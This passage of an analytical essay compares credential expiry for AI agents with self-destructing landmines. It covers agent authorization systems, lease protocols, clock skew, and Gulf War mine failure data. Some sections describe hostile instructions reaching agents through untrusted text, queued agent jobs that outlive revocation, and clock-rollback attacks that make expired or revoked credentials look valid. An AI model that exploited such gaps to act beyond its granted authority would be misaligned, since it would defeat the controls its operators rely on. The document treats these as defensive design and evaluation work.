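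Little of this improvement seems to come from expiry. In a separate controlled scenario, AGENTCAP blocked all three malicious calls, while a simpler system that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before its allowance ran out. A hostile instruction usually reaches the agent while the agent's credentials are valid, and it can take effect within seconds. AGENTCAP stops such attacks with other checks. For example, it refuses a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text. A short lifetime limits how long an attacker can misuse a permission, but until the permission expires, it works for misuse as well as for proper use.

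In the delegation tests, which bear more directly on expiry, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Processing a three-level chain took a median of about 0.15 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to check only the last token.

*Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives each grant two time limits. A low-trust agent can use its grant within a six-hour window, but only for five minutes after its first access. A high-trust agent has a one-day window and two hours after first access. Starting the shorter limit at first access matters because agents can be slow. In the tests, low-trust agents took an average of 138 seconds from starting up to retrieving the permitted data, which would have used almost half of the five minutes if the limit had begun at startup. The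 website fetches the session key from the issuer at login and then enforces the shorter limit itself. It ended every expired session in the tests, though there were only five trials for each condition and trust level.

Tallam built and tested the core of a policy engine, and the rule that delegated authority can only shrink held in every trial. The full architecture has not yet been tested on a live agent benchmark. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization, single out two unsolved problems: enforcement at the moment an agent calls a tool, and limiting the combined effect of many individually permitted actions. Expiry helps with the second only by leaving less time for those actions.

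Agent protocols add few rules about expiry. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, the November 2025 version of its authorization rules uses OAuth and requires servers to check that a token is meant for them. It does not standardize checks on the purpose of each call or the origin of its arguments. An MCP server that follows OAuth must therefore refuse expired tokens, but OAuth lets the issuer choose how long they last.

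### Who ends the danger

A token's expiry depends on other machines, whereas a mine has its own timer to put it out of action. The token's user and issuer can choose the expiry date but cannot make a relying party enforce it, so the two technologies fail in different ways.

Mines that fail to self-destruct are scattered across the field, whereas failures to enforce a token's expiry are concentrated in particular services. If one service in ten ignores expiry dates, it will accept every expired token meant for it, including copies stolen years ago. A tester therefore needs to try each service, but one expired token is usually enough because a service runs the same code for every request.

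Repair is also far easier in software. A programmer who corrects the faulty check disables all the old tokens at once, wherever the copies are, which nobody can do for the duds in a minefield. A crash is safer than a stopped mine timer, because a relying party that is not running gives nobody access.

Self-deactivation has a closer equivalent in software than self-destruction does. Once the issuer deletes a reference token's record, the token is like a mine with a dead battery. The string can no longer be matched to a user or a scope, and Richer advises issuers to return nothing about such a token except that it is inactive. Even a relying party that never checks expiry dates then has no permissions to apply.

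## Clocks, batteries and backups: what makes expiry reliable

A mine or a relying party can end a permission without receiving a message because it already holds the end time. It still needs an accurate enough clock and may need a backup. Computer scientists worked out the clock requirement while trying to keep copies of files up to date. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, used "lease" to mean a renewable, time-limited right over data.

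### A ten-second lease

Their example is a workstation with no disk, which fetches a typesetting program from a file server and keeps a copy in memory. The copy saves time, but it goes out of date if somebody installs a new version on the server. The server therefore sends a ten-second lease with the file, and during that time it won't change the file without the workstation's approval. If the user runs the program again after five seconds, the workstation uses its copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, it must check with the server first.

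Suppose an administrator installs a new version six seconds into the lease. The server requests the workstation's approval, and if the workstation approves, it discards its copy. If no answer comes, the server makes the change when the lease expires four seconds later. The workstation may have crashed, or the network may have lost the request or the answer. The server doesn't need to know which, because in every case the workstation's right to use the copy has ended.

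Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the later version of the Andrew file system, whose leases in effect never ended. An Andrew server notified workstations of changes, but if it couldn't reach one, it made the change anyway. That workstation could keep using an old copy until it next contacted the server, which might take ten minutes.

Leases also survive a server crash. A server that loses its record of leases can refuse all changes after restarting for as long as the longest term it ever granted, so that term is all it has to store permanently. A relying party that loses its list of revoked tokens could do much the same. If no token lasts more than five minutes, it can refuse all requests for five minutes, by which time every token revoked before the crash has expired. With Bertocci's 245-day sample token, it would have to refuse requests for eight months.

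Short terms can add little overhead. Gray and Cheriton modelled the V operating system using a record of its file traffic. When workstations did not share files, a ten-second lease cut the messages needed to keep copies current by 90%, compared with checking on every read. Permanent leases would have reduced the server's total traffic by only about another 4%. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest a similar arrangement for AI agents, which would have to keep refreshing tokens that last about five minutes. A revocation then takes effect when the next refresh fails, although each refresh delays the agent's work.

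Leases are only partly comparable to tokens, because Gray and Cheriton assume that the workstation stops using its copy when the lease ends. A thief with a stolen token has no reason to stop, so the relying party has to reject the token after its expiry date.

### Which clock errors are dangerous

A lease is unsafe if the clock runs slow on the workstation holding it or fast on the server, because the server may then change the file while the workstation still treats its copy as current. The opposite errors only waste time, since the workstation gives up its copy sooner than necessary.

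For safety, the holder stops early. Gray and Cheriton shorten the holder's term by the time the lease took to arrive plus an allowance for clock error. If the lease takes 0.1 seconds to arrive and the allowance is 0.4 seconds, a ten-second lease gives the workstation 9.5 seconds of use. *Bodega* (2025), a design for databases that keep several copies of their data, applies the allowance to both machines. The holder stops early by that amount, and the machine that granted the lease waits longer by the same amount if it receives no message.

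The clocks don't have to show the same time of day. If the server sends the term as a duration, such as "ten seconds", each machine can count it on its own clock, and only the clocks' speeds matter. Trencséni (2026), in *PaxosLease Revisited*, gives the exact condition for a system in which several machines jointly grant a lease to one of them. Let the holder count a term H, let the granting machines refuse other applicants for a term G, and let every clock run within a fraction ρ of the correct speed. The worst case is a slow clock at the holder and a fast one at a granting machine, so the lease is safe if

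H × (1 + ρ) ≤ G × (1 − ρ).

If the holder counts 300 seconds and any clock may run up to 1% fast or slow, the granting machines must wait about 306 seconds. The rule holds even if two of the machines have clocks set to different years.

A restart can undo this protection because the machine may lose its record of the leases it granted. Trencséni requires a machine that has lost this record to stay silent for at least the holder's full term plus the allowance for clock speed. In a computer check of the rules, making the wait one unit shorter allowed two machines to hold the lease at once. The original 2012 protocol, which two database systems used, had other faults of this kind. If a holder renewed its lease and one of the granting machines restarted, two machines could end up holding the lease.

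A mine also counts a duration on its own clock, so it doesn't need to know the date. A JWT carries an absolute expiry date. The issuer sets the date by its own clock and the relying party checks it against another, so an error in either clock moves the end of the permission. Tokens use dates because the relying party isn't involved when the issuer creates the token and may first receive it days later. The token's "issued at" time also comes from the issuer's clock. A relying party can count a duration only from an event it records itself, as Kim and Kim's website does when it allows five minutes from an agent's first access.

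### Five minutes of tolerance

Because clocks differ, many relying parties accept a token for a short time after it expires. Suppose an issuer creates a token at 10:00 that expires at 10:05, and the relying party tolerates five minutes of clock difference. If both clocks are right, the token works until 10:10, twice its intended life. If the relying party's clock is five minutes slow, the token works until 10:15.

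Tolerances of this size are common defaults. Microsoft's .NET framework allows 300 seconds unless the developer changes the setting, according to source code quoted in Nefedov's *Dotnet authentication clock skew*. Okta's *The Effect of System Clock Skew on Authentication Flows* gives the same default for the company's sign-in library. Materialize publishes documentation for another token library, which allows 60 seconds and rejects tokens with no expiry date by default. Auth0 allows only five seconds for tokens from outside identity providers, so five minutes is evidently not technically necessary.

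The tolerance is a fixed amount, so it affects short tokens most:

| Token's stated life | Actual life with 5 s tolerance | With 60 s | With 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 35 s | 90 s | 330 s |
| 5 minutes | 305 s | 360 s | 600 s |
| 1 day | 86,405 s | 86,460 s | 86,700 s |

A service with a 300-second tolerance would accept AGENTCAP's 30-second permission to send money for five and a half minutes, eleven times its intended life. The same tolerance would extend a one-day token's life by about a third of one percent.

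A lease's safety margin makes the holder stop before the lease expires, whereas a token's tolerance lets the holder continue after the token expires. Developers allow the extra time because rejecting tokens early would turn away users whose tokens are still valid. An issuer that knows the tolerance can subtract it from the token's life, but only if the token is meant to last longer than the tolerance, since with a tolerance of 300 seconds even a one-second token works for 301 seconds.

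### Clocks that are wrong or set back

A tolerance of a few minutes does not help when a clock is wrong by years. Most computers correct their clocks through the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which gets the time from other machines. *Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) describes a failure on 19 November 2012, when the clocks on two important US Navy time servers went back about 12 years. Login servers, telephone exchanges and routers that depended on them stopped working properly.

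Malhotra and colleagues also scanned the internet in 2015 and found 1.7 million time servers that were wrong by at least ten seconds. NTP clients are normally good at discarding answers from bad servers, so most of these errors probably didn't spread to other computers. The greater weakness was that computers rarely checked who had sent a time message, so an attacker who controlled the network between a computer and its time server could move the computer's clock by hours or even years.

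A clock set forward locks users out by making valid credentials look expired, while a clock set back makes expired credentials look valid. Suppose a token is valid from 10:00 to 10:05, and at 11:02 somebody sets the relying service's clock back an hour. The service reads the time as 10:02 and accepts the token. Jones and colleagues define an optional "not before" date for JWTs, which stops a service from accepting a token too early. That check would reject the token if the clock had gone back 12 years, but it doesn't help here because 10:02 is within the token's valid period.

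Setting a clock back can also weaken revocation, which serves as a backup to expiry. Malhotra and colleagues describe this problem for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Browsers could ask an online service whether the issuer had revoked a certificate, but several major browsers accepted the certificate if they got no answer. A computer might also hold a downloaded list of revoked certificates. An attacker could move the clock forward so that the computer discarded the list as out of date, then move it back to a time before the certificate expired. The computer could then accept a certificate that had both expired and been revoked.

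Better clocks help with ordinary errors. *LeaseGuard* (2025), another lease protocol for databases, relies on clocks that report their margin of error, and notes that their use has become more common. Such a clock might put the time between 10:04:58 and 10:05:01. To be safe, a service would refuse a token that expires at 10:05:00, because it may already have expired. This works only if the reported range contains the true time, so it does not protect a service whose time source gives deliberately false readings.

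### How a mine's timer uses its margin

The US Army's mine-warfare manual describes a common life cycle for scatterable mines. After landing, the mine waits through a short arming delay and tests its own circuits. It then stays active until somebody sets it off or it self-destructs, 80% to 100% of the way through its set time. The self-test can find a fault that is already present, but not one that cold, water or damage causes a week later.

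GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives the usual self-destruct settings as 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days. Mines begin to self-destruct at 80% of the set time, which is 3 hours 12 minutes, 38 hours 24 minutes and 12 days. The margin comes before the set time, as it does for the holder of a lease. Soldiers who wait the full four hours before crossing should find no live mines, but the unit that laid the minefield can't count on it being complete for the last 48 minutes.

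The margin can also fall after the set time. *TM 9-1345-203-12*, a US Army operator's manual, covers a small mine that soldiers can place by hand to deter pursuers. It self-destructs after four hours "plus 0-20 percent", so it may stay live until 4 hours 48 minutes, and anyone who relies on the four-hour figure may arrive while it is still live. The manual tells soldiers to leave the area and not return.

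Both margins depend on the timer running at nearly the right speed. The same manual forbids using the mine below −25°F (about −32°C) because it may self-destruct within five minutes or later than programmed. An early explosion endangers the soldiers who placed the mine, and a late one endangers people who arrive after the programmed time. A limit on clock error holds only in the conditions for which the designer has established it.

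### Active and passive endings

Self-destruction is an active ending because several parts must work at the right moment. Using a scheduled job to remove an agent's administrator rights is active too. A passive ending needs no such action. For example, a mine that needs battery power to fire can no longer do so once its battery runs down.

Passive expiry, such as a battery running out, is hard to time because battery life varies with temperature, age and manufacture. The battery must also last longer than the longest timer setting. GAO describes US self-destructing mines whose batteries should run out within 120 days, even if the unit chose a four-hour setting. A battery is therefore a poor way to reopen a road the same day, but a good way to keep a mine from staying live for years if its timer fails.

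Token expiry depends on the service actively checking the date, although a service that is switched off admits nobody. The danger is that the date check fails while the service keeps running and accepts expired tokens. A well-designed service therefore grants access only when the check confirms that the token hasn't expired, just as some mines can fire only while a battery supplies current.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes limiting credentials by the number of operations instead of by time alone. An agent that makes ten calls a second can make 3,000 during a five-minute token's life, but an allowance of 20 operations runs out in two seconds. Like a battery that drains only with use, the allowance stays full if a stolen credential goes unused, so the credential still needs an expiry date. The services that accept it must also share one count, because three services that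 each count to 20 separately would allow the agent 60 operations.

### When one cause defeats both mechanisms

A backup is most valuable when it fails for different reasons from the first mechanism. If self-destruction fails in 10% of mines of a given type and self-deactivation fails in 1%, the type only just meets the limits in Amended Protocol II, and only if the two failures are independent. One mine in a thousand then still works, which is the most the protocol permits.

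Now suppose that a fraction c of the self-destruction failures have a cause that also defeats the backup. In the remaining failures, the backup still fails 1% of the time. The share of mines left working is

0.10 × (c + (1 − c) × 0.01).

| Failures with a shared cause (c) | Mines still working, out of 10,000 | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | At the limit |
| 1% | 20 | 2 times |
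| 5% | 60 | 6 times |
| 20% | 208 | 21 times |

These values of c are illustrative, but they show that slight dependence is enough to miss the required reliability. At 5%, about 6 mines in 1,000 still work. Even a perfect backup, one that worked in every mine unaffected by the shared cause, would leave 5 in 1,000, so the manufacturer has to remove the shared cause or make self-destruction more reliable. With c at 5% and the same backup, self-destruction could fail in no more than about 1.7% of mines to meet the requirement.

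Two safety mechanisms that share a part don't always fail together. Suppose a mine's self-destruct timer and firing circuit use the same battery, and it dies on the first day. The mine can't self-destruct, but it can't fire either, because the dead battery has deactivated it. A fault that stops the timer and also slows the battery's drain is more dangerous, because it leaves the mine live for longer. Extreme cold might do both. Disconnecting the self-destruction circuit in healthy mines won't reveal such a fault, because the test doesn't reproduce the cold's effect on the battery.

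The US Department of Defense told GAO that self-destruction was 99.99% reliable and self-deactivation more than 99.999% reliable, much better than the treaty requires. If the second figure describes the backup alone and the failures are independent, fewer than one mine in a billion would still work. Nobody could test enough mines to confirm that rate, so it depends on the assumption of independence. If 5% of the self-destruction failures had a cause that also disabled the backup, about five mines in a million would still work, which is thousands of times worse but still 200 times better than the treaty limit. If self-destruction is as reliable in the field as the department said, the quality of the backup hardly matters.

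### What backs up a token's expiry date

A token has no battery, but if the date check fails, the issuer or the relying party can end access in other ways. For example, the issuer can retire the key that signed the token. Once a relying party stops trusting that key, it rejects every token signed with it, whatever their dates. This can protect a service that checks signatures but ignores dates, but not one that skips both checks or one that keeps accepting the old key, as happened in a case described later.

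Closing a user's account can block access even if the token still looks valid, provided the service that accepts the token checks the account on each request. This protection is most independent of the token's issuer when the service keeps its own record of accounts. If the service copies account status from the issuer once a day, a fault at the issuer can leave both the token and the account active.

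Revocation and expiry back each other up during a network failure, but a clock failure can undermine both. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal from the company ChainIT, requires a relying party to confirm that a credential has not been revoked, using either a live check or a sufficiently recent signed status report. If the relying party uses a status report and somebody sets its clock back, an old report may look recent and an expired credential may look valid. A live check avoids this problem.

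None of these backups is fully independent of the issuer if an attacker steals its signing key. The attacker can create new tokens with any date, and revoking the old ones doesn't prevent this. Retiring the key would help, but the issuer first has to discover the theft. The relying party can limit some of the damage by itself, for example by keeping its own list of what each account may do. It can also reject tokens with unusually long lives, but an attacker could pass that check by creating a new short-lived token every few minutes.

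The date check and its backup can also fail together because neither applies to the action that does the harm. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that has already queued a job with another service. That job may still run after the operator has cancelled the task, revoked the token and stopped the agent's process. In their small test suite, late actions went ahead when the operator only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority at its source. They failed when the service carrying them out also had a barrier against the old authority. If a service gives no evidence either way, Zhu and Wang report the outcome as "indeterminate", so a timeout never counts as proof that the authority has ended.

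### Conditions for reliable expiry

The cases that follow test six conditions:

1. Whatever enforces the end holds the end time in advance and can act on it without a message.
2. Its clock error has a known limit under the conditions of actual use, and any margin makes the danger end early instead of late.
3. If the clock, the power or the check fails, the dangerous function stops.
4. The causes that defeat the first mechanism leave the backup working, and testers have looked for shared causes among real failures.
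5. The limit applies at the point where the harm would occur, including to work that an agent has already handed to another service.
6. Somebody checks after the set time that the function has ended, by testing each service that accepts the token or enough mines to reveal the failure rate that matters.

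## Whether self-destructing mines have expired as designed

In 1991 US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines over Iraq and Kuwait, the largest US combat use of the newer types. Eleven years later, at a congressman's request, GAO assembled the evidence on how those mines had performed, but by then many of the records were missing or inconsistent. The official reliability figures and the clearance results differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

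### Three failure rates for one family of mines

The Defense Department's 99.99% figure for self-destruction came from tests of nearly 67,000 anti-tank and anti-personnel mines at a proving ground over 14 years. Its mine programme office reported that the tests left no live mines. This is strong evidence that the mines are reliable under the test conditions. At 90% confidence, the result puts the rate of live mines under those conditions below about 1 in 29,000, while Amended Protocol II allows up to 1 in 1,000.

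The Army's 1998 field manual gives a much higher failure rate, warning soldiers that 2 to 5% of US scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended and that they must treat any mine they find after the set time as unexploded ordnance. The services reported using 117,634 mines in the Gulf War. About 12 of those would have failed at the department's rate, and between 2,350 and 5,900 at the manual's.

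These figures may count different things. A mine that never arms after landing can still be intact after its set time. A soldier who finds it will call it a dud, but a tester who counts only live mines will leave it out. Nearly all the mines used in the Gulf were Gators, which aircraft drop in bombs that hold both anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. In tests, 3% of the Gator anti-tank mines that survived landing failed to arm, as did 5% of the anti-personnel mines. Both rates fall within the manual's range. GAO did not reconcile the figures, and the department gave GAO no prewar reliability test records for any of the mine types used in the Gulf.

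### What a clearance company found in Kuwait

After the war, Kuwait hired contractors to clear the battlefield in seven sectors. Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), an American company, took about 3,100 square kilometres around Al Jaber airbase. It employed more than 500 people there, including about 150 retired US military bomb-disposal experts. In its report to the US Army, CMS listed 1,977 American scatterable mines that had failed to self-destruct. Kuwait paid CMS by the area it cleared, so inflating the count would not have earned the company more money.

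The table sets its finds against the services' own figures for use. ADAM and RAAM are mines that the Marines fired from artillery.

| Mine | Reported used in the whole war | Duds found in the CMS sector | Finds as a share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gator, anti-tank | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| Gator, anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
| ADAM, anti-personnel | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| RAAM, anti-tank | 432 | 746 | 173% |
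| All | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |

The last column compares finds in one sector with use across the whole war, so it understates the Gators' dud rate. The artillery mines differ because the Marines used them to strengthen their defences north of Al Jaber, and many probably landed in or near the CMS sector.

CMS found about 168 times as many duds in its sector as the department's rate predicts for the entire war. Experts inside the department told GAO that some mines might have malfunctioned or troops might have misused them, that the true dud rate might be higher than the official one, or that US forces might have used many thousands more mines than they reported. Unreported use may well have contributed, but it can't explain the whole difference. US forces took 2.2 million mines of all types to the region, and even if they had scattered every one, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have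 left only about 220 duds.

### The Pentagon's objections

The department told GAO that its draft was flawed and relied on unreliable data. Its best example was the RAAM mine. CMS reported finding 746 RAAM duds, but Marine records showed only 432 of the mines fired. CMS had also labelled these duds M75, the designation of another anti-tank mine, which the department says it did not use in the war. Either CMS misidentified many of the duds or the Marines fired at least 83 shells instead of the 48 in their records. GAO did not resolve the discrepancy.

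The objection weakens CMS's credibility on artillery mines more than it supports the official rate. Excluding all RAAMs leaves 1,231 duds, of which 1,046 are Gators. That is about 90 times the number the department's rate predicts for all the Gators dropped in the war. If 99.99% of all mines disappeared on time, CMS must have misidentified about 99 of every 100 Gators it reported.

GAO replied that the department had criticized the CMS data without supplying any of its own. The department's project manager for mines had visited the clearance work in 1992 and thought its techniques and records were thorough and accurate. The Army had also used CMS's data to compare the costs of clearing duds and of adding self-destruct fuses to cluster bomblets, and the department had sent the results to Congress in 2000.

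The department also complained that GAO confused mines with other unexploded ordnance and so exaggerated both the failures of mines and the casualties they had caused. CMS did find nearly 118,000 American bomblets that were not mines, but GAO listed them separately and the 1,977 excludes them. The department's complaint about casualties was stronger, because the services attributed none of their 1,364 dead and injured to American mines. GAO said only that the exact source of 142 casualties from explosions was uncertain and that some might have involved American mines.

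### Armed and unarmed duds

A dud that never armed is far less dangerous than one whose timer failed after it armed. If 3% of the anti-tank mines and 5% of the anti-personnel mines failed to arm, as the Gator tests suggest, the war would have left about 4,000 unarmed Gators. That is nearly four times as many as CMS found, so failures to arm could account for every Gator on its list. The 99.99% figure could then be roughly right for armed mines, but it couldn't be used to estimate how many mines a farmer will find.

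The mix of mine types does not fit this explanation. Each bomb drops at least three anti-tank mines for every anti-personnel mine, so unarmed anti-tank mines should outnumber unarmed anti-personnel mines by about two to one, but CMS found four anti-personnel duds for every anti-tank dud. Misidentification might explain the difference, or the anti-personnel mines might have failed much more often after arming.

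In a later test of the Volcano, another American scatterable system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way. GAO lists 32 of these failures: 24 mines never armed, six exploded early, one exploded late, and one was a hazardous dud, which could still explode. Most of the intact mines in that list were therefore unarmed, though the other 34 failures might change the proportion.

Former CMS staff disputed that the Kuwaiti duds were inert. They told GAO that the mines had failed to self-destruct and that crews treated them as hazardous. Some believed they had seen Gator duds explode spontaneously more than a year after the war, and they suspected the desert heat was the cause. During Gator testing, one anti-tank mine failed to explode when testers triggered it but activated when someone picked it up and shook it.

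### The Kuwaiti count against the treaty limits

Amended Protocol II postdates the Gulf War, so its limits for anti-personnel mines are used here only for comparison. US forces reported using 27,967 anti-personnel mines. If all had armed, about 2,800 could have remained after 30 days under the 10% limit, and 28 could still have been working after 120 days under the limit of 1 in 1,000. CMS found 1,026 in its sector.

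GAO's figures do not include how many Gators landed in the sector, so they are not enough to determine whether the mines met the 10% limit there. The 841 anti-personnel duds would be within the limit if at least 8,410 anti-personnel Gators had landed and armed in the sector, nearly a third of all those dropped in the war.

The anti-tank duds allow a rough estimate of how many mines landed in the sector. An Air Force Gator bomb holds 72 anti-tank and 22 anti-personnel mines. If the 205 anti-tank duds were the 3% that never arm, about 6,800 anti-tank mines and 2,100 anti-personnel mines would have landed there. The 841 anti-personnel duds would be 40% of those 2,100. Even excluding the 5% that never arm, more than a third of the armed anti-personnel mines would have failed to self-destruct. This estimate is fragile because it assumes that CMS identified both types correctly and found both equally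 well. But it is a good reason not to treat the overall figure of 1.7% as proof that the anti-personnel mines would have passed.

The mines would have missed the 120-day limit if more than 28 of the 1,026 anti-personnel duds, or about 3%, could still work as mines after 120 days, even assuming that every mine elsewhere in the war had expired as designed. CMS's count does not separate working mines from dead ones. In the Volcano test, one of the 25 itemized duds was hazardous, and the same proportion in Kuwait would be about 41 duds. However, a single case is far too little evidence to rely on, and a mine with a dead battery may be hazardous to handle even if it can no longer function as a mine. The clearance data therefore refute the claim that almost nothing remains on the ground, but they do not show whether the battery backup worked.

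### Why mines fail outside the proving ground

Other tests after the war found faults in several American systems. An Army study in July 2000 found dud rates above 7% for RAAM mines with short-duration fuses and above 10% for those with long-duration fuses. The Army suspended a production lot of ADAM mines that failed a reliability test. It also suspended the SLAM, a small attack munition, after some failed to self-destruct at the selected time, and warned soldiers never to approach an armed one.

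GAO does not divide the RAAM rates into armed and unarmed duds. According to the department, every US mine since 1970 has used the same self-destruction and self-deactivation design, so a design fault in RAAM could appear in all the others.

Terrain can cause problems before a mine's self-destruct timer is due to act. Army manuals warn that self-destructing mines become less reliable on sand, vegetation, hillsides, snow and hard surfaces. ADAM and RAAM mines must come to rest within 30 seconds of impact or they will not arm. Between 5 and 15% of scatterable mines land on their edges. In the Gulf, blowing sand covered surface mines and exposed buried ones, so a clearance crew could miss a dud that later reappeared.

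Proving-ground tests can leave out such conditions. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) describes this problem for artillery rockets carrying bomblets, which are simpler than mines. In acceptance tests, dud rates ranged from 2% to 23% across production lots. The 23% rate came from rockets that the Army had cooled to −25°F (about −32°C) and not retested at temperatures like those in the Gulf. The Army kept no data on dud rates in combat, so it could not compare them with the test results.

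The 67,000 mine tests are a large sample, but GAO's account gives little detail about the ground, the weather or the age of the mines. In 2020 Pentagon officials made an even stronger claim, putting the chance that an anti-personnel mine would stay active past its set period at 6 in a million (The Washington Times, 2020). Demonstrating that rate by testing alone, at 90% confidence, would take about 384,000 tests without a failure.

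### Minefields that nobody recorded

A mine's timer helps soldiers only if they know where the mine is and when the timer started. One Army report after the Gulf War found that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them. During the ground offensive, American units found themselves moving through Gator minefields that nobody had told them about. According to another report, neither the Air Force nor the Navy could accurately track where Gator minefields were or how long they would last.

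A unit in that position gains nothing from a 48-hour setting, because it has to treat the area as live for 15 days, the longest setting, and may not know which day to count from. Some American commanders were reluctant to use mines where their own troops might later have to pass.

Bomb-disposal teams' procedure for Gator duds is to wait 22 days, the 15-day maximum plus a margin of about 50%, and then normally to blow the mines up from a distance. The wait reduces the chance that a late mine explodes beside them, but it would not have protected anyone from the explosions a year later that CMS staff described.

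### Ukraine and Iran

Russia has used mines with expiry mechanisms in Ukraine alongside many that have none. Human Rights Watch (2022) identified the POM-2, a tripwire-activated anti-personnel mine with a self-destruct mechanism, and the newer POM-3, which responds to vibrations in the ground. Armament Research Services' *Russian POM-3 anti-personnel landmines documented in Ukraine (2022)* describes the POM-3 as staying armed for a variable period and then disarming itself.

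These reports establish which mines Russia has used but not how often they fail. Human Rights Watch published a photograph of an intact POM-3 that deminers found in the Kharkiv region in March 2022 after its parachute failed to deploy correctly, but one faulty landing doesn't show how many others there were. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of mines laid, the dates and settings, and a count of what remained. Handicap International's *Landmine use in Ukraine* (2026) reports at least 13 types of Russian anti-personnel mine and explains that investigators cannot survey their use systematically while fighting blocks access.

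Soldiers also alter the mines. Fenix Insight's *POM-3 modified for dropping by UAV* (2025) describes POM-3s with heated plastic pipe moulded over the cap and an added fuse, so that a drone can drop them one at a time. It is unclear whether the soldiers remove the parachute. A manufacturer's reliability tests would reveal little about a mine that has been altered and released in a way its designers didn't plan for.

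In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian media published photographs of what looked like BLU-91/B mines, the Gator's anti-tank type, near Shiraz. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. But three weapons experts consulted by the investigative group Bellingcat recognized the mine, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have it. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked the Pentagon to explain the reported use in or near populated areas.

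The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* quotes a report by the Iranian news agency Tasnim that the devices had killed several people, especially in the village of Kafari. Tasnim described them as packages like food cans that explode when opened. The BLU-91/B in fact responds to the magnetic field of a large vehicle, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it can also explode when civilians move it. The mountains beside the village contain several missile sites, which would explain why someone wanted to stop vehicles there.

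A mine that appears intact in a photograph may still be working as designed. The Open Source Munitions Portal notes that the BLU-91/B has three self-destruct settings, and a mine on the longest setting would still be in place nearly two weeks after the drop. If the reports are accurate, the deaths near Shiraz probably happened within the mines' intended lives, so they would not be evidence about the timers' reliability. They would be relevant to whether a minefield that lasts only days is still too dangerous for civilians.

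### The American case for mines that expire

In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, now called Secretary of War, lifted the limits that the Biden administration put on anti-personnel mines in 2022. The limits had barred using the mines outside the Korean peninsula, but Mutalov (2024) reported in *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* that President Biden later approved sending some to Ukraine. Hegseth's memo (Department of War, 2025) lets regional commanders authorize mines anywhere in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. It describes mines as a way for a small force to delay, channel and stop a larger one.

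The memo keeps a ban on "persistent" mines, defined as those without self-destruction and self-deactivation. All activated mines must be designed to destroy themselves within 30 days and have a self-deactivating backup. These rules go further than Amended Protocol II because they cover anti-vehicle mines and hand-placed mines. Hegseth ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, and the interim rules apply until he signs one. In its April 2026 letter, Human Rights Watch was still asking the department to clarify its current policy.

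These rules are based on the argument that mines adequately limit the risk to civilians if they reliably expire in a time suited to the threat. However, the memo defines a non-persistent mine by the mechanisms inside it, so a mine whose timer and battery backup both fail still counts as non-persistent. The memo also orders the services to keep checking the reliability of those mechanisms in the stockpile. Publishing the results, with armed and unarmed duds counted separately, would answer most of the questions left over from Kuwait. On the present evidence, it is plausible that very few American mines remain able to function for months, but much less plausible that nearly all of them self-destruct on time.

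A farmer cannot tell a dead mine from a live one, so a field with 20 unarmed duds may stay unused for as long as a field with 20 live mines. Clearance also puts workers at risk. GAO reports that 84 died while removing munitions of every kind from the Kuwaiti battlefield.

Expiry greatly reduces how long mines stay dangerous. Suppose a unit lays 1,000 anti-personnel mines that only just meet the treaty limits, and crews clear the area after ten years. All 1,000 may be live for 30 days, 100 of them for another 90 days, and one until clearance. That totals about 42,500 mine-days. A thousand mines that never expire would be live for 3.65 million mine-days, about 86 times as many. Even if the timers failed several times as often as the treaty allows, the gap would remain large.

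That calculation favours expiry because it treats every day as equally dangerous. Civilians may be fleeing along the mined road during the first week, while a persistent minefield behind a guarded fence may injure nobody in ten years. Self-destruction also adds a danger, because people nearby cannot predict when the mine will explode. Whether the early harm is tolerable also depends on what the mines achieve. For the Gulf War, the department could show GAO no evidence that its 118,000 mines had killed an enemy soldier, destroyed a vehicle or restricted the enemy's movement. Such effects may have gone unrecorded, but there is little evidence from the war that the military benefit outweighed the risk.

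The comparison with persistent mines matters only if a commander would otherwise use them. American forces have largely replaced their persistent mines with self-destructing ones. They held 2.9 million mines without self-destruction in 2002, but by 2020 the Department of Defense said its operational inventory contained no persistent mines. Hegseth's policy, however, replaced one that allowed no anti-personnel mines outside Korea. Expiring anti-personnel mines used elsewhere would therefore not replace persistent ones, and the 42,500 mine-days would add to the total. Russia's practice in Ukraine is no better evidence of replacement, since its forces use expiring mines alongside old Soviet types.

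Hegseth's memo also permits the services to acquire systems that soldiers can activate remotely when a threat is likely and deactivate when it subsides. Soldiers could deactivate such a system at a ceasefire instead of waiting for a timer, though it would still need an expiry time in case the deactivation signal failed.

### The Ottawa Convention's answer

The Ottawa Convention, in force since 1999, bans anti-personnel mines that explode when a victim sets them off, and makes no exception for those that expire. The central reason, according to the campaign against landmines and cluster munitions (ICBL-CMC) in *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), is that nobody can aim a mine at a particular person, so it injures whoever triggers it, whether a soldier or a child. A timer shortens the period in which this can happen, but until it runs out, the mine still cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.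 Amnesty International objected that Hegseth's decision would weaken the worldwide prohibition as well as endanger civilians directly.

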